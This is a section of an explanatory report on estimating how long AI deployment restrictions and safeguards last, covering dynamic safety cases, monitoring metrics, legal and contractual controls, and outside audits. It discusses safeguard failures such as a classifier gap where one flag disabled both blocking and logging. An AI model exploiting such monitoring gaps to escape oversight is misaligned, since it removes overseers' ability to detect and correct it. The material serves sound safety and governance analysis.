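Gaps in older tests and training systems are another reason for caution. A configuration error gave Claude internet access during hacking tests in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover the resulting incident until August. The errors involved different systems, but both lasted for months at a company that publishes more about its safeguards than most, so an analyst should not assume a gap share of zero for a developer that publishes nothing.

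### Continuously updated safety cases

The third approach is to keep revising the assessment after release. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated system for this. The developer breaks a safety case into claims and links each claim to its evidence and to measurements that could prove it wrong. When a measurement crosses a set limit, the system flags every conclusion that depends on the linked claim, and people decide how to revise the case.

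The method comes from self-driving cars, where the safety standard UL 4600 recommends tracking such measurements after launch. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate it on a template for arguing that an AI model does not pose an unacceptable hacking risk. The demonstration shows that the method can represent an AI safety argument, but not how well it would work at a company under pressure to release its next model. Cârlan and colleagues also stress that the original argument still has to be sound, particularly for severe risks.

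For deployment restrictions, the developer could track assumptions like these. The limits in the table are illustrative.

| Assumption | What to measure | When to revise the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Only vetted organizations use the model | Organizations with access, and their agent-hours | Either is 25% above the launch forecast |
| A classifier checks every request | Test requests sent through each route | One gets through |
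| Agents ask before acting | Share of sessions with approvals switched off | The share rises by five percentage points |
| The developer keeps the weights private | Security tests and alerts | Any sign of unauthorized copying |

The table in Anthropic's October 2025 report was a step toward such a system. It listed the assumptions and what might overturn them, but readers had to wait for the next report to learn whether any assumption had failed.

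More frequent checks can greatly reduce the error. In the first example of widening access, exposure rose from 200,000 to 2 million agent-hours a month. If that change happened at a random time between quarterly reviews, it would go unnoticed for a month and a half on average, and the estimate would miss 2.7 million agent-hours. With weekly checks it would miss about 0.2 million.

Updating can also raise the credit for a restriction that lasts. In the earlier example, five lapses in 60 restriction-months gave a new restriction a 40% chance of lasting a year. If it survives that year, the total becomes five lapses in 72 restriction-months, and its chance of lasting another year rises to 46%. A fixed time limit would give it no further credit, even though the evidence for its durability had improved.

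Developers need to forecast whether a restriction will last, even if they check it every week. A developer deciding in December whether to release a model has to consider how people will use it next year, and learning in June that a restriction has lapsed can't change that decision. If the developer has published the weights by then, updating the risk assessment won't restore the restriction.

A system that depends on measurements can also go wrong when they stop. On the contractor platforms, the flag that disabled blocking also disabled logging. A monitoring system that counted suspicious requests would have found none and might have given the restriction more credit. It should treat missing data as a warning and test that each safeguard still responds.

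Frequent updates could give restrictions too little credit when a change is temporary. An estimate that projects the latest state forward will swing sharply if the government takes a model offline for 19 days or a developer briefly lifts a limit by mistake. When restrictions can return, the analyst should average over the likely periods with and without them.

### Evidence that would justify more credit

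The most important evidence concerns what makes a restriction harder to drop. If a safeguard doubles the median time to lapse from six months to 12, the 24-month credit for a 90% cut rises from 30% to 49%. Nobody has measured how much longer a law, a contract or an audit makes an AI restriction last, so an analyst has to judge each one by who can end the restriction and who would notice.

A legal restriction deserves more credit when the developer needs someone else's agreement to change it. Under 10 CFR 61.59, a commercial operator can bury other people's waste only on land that the federal or a state government owns, so someone is still responsible for the site if the company closes. An AI company could similarly need a regulator's approval before widening access. But a legal restriction may not last if an official can withdraw it at any time, and the order against Fable 5 ended after 18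 days.

A contract can work similarly if it gives a customer or partner the right to enforce a limit and that party would lose something by waiving it. Ordinary terms of service leave control with the developer, who writes, enforces and can change them. Anthropic's ban on building competing models with Claude may be sincere and commercially useful, but the company had doubts about enforcing it.

Technical enforcement is stronger evidence that a restriction works now than that it will last. If a browser can't submit forms, the restriction works without users' cooperation, but a developer can add form submission in the next update. The classifier gap came from a single software flag. A risk model could reasonably give more credit if changing the control required two teams to approve it, left a permanent record, and triggered a fresh test of every route.

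Outside audits help most with undetected gaps, if the auditors can test the systems themselves. Auditors who see only a developer's report can find weak arguments in it but will probably miss a platform that it leaves out. An audit's usefulness also depends on its terms. In METR's November review, Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything removed. According to The Next Web, a trust that helps govern Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so by mid-August 2026.

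An audit also becomes less reliable as time passes. If auditors confirm in March that a classifier covers every route, a risk model can set the estimated share of time with a coverage gap close to zero for March. It should then raise that estimate over time until the next audit, just as an engineer trusts a relief valve less the longer it has gone untested.
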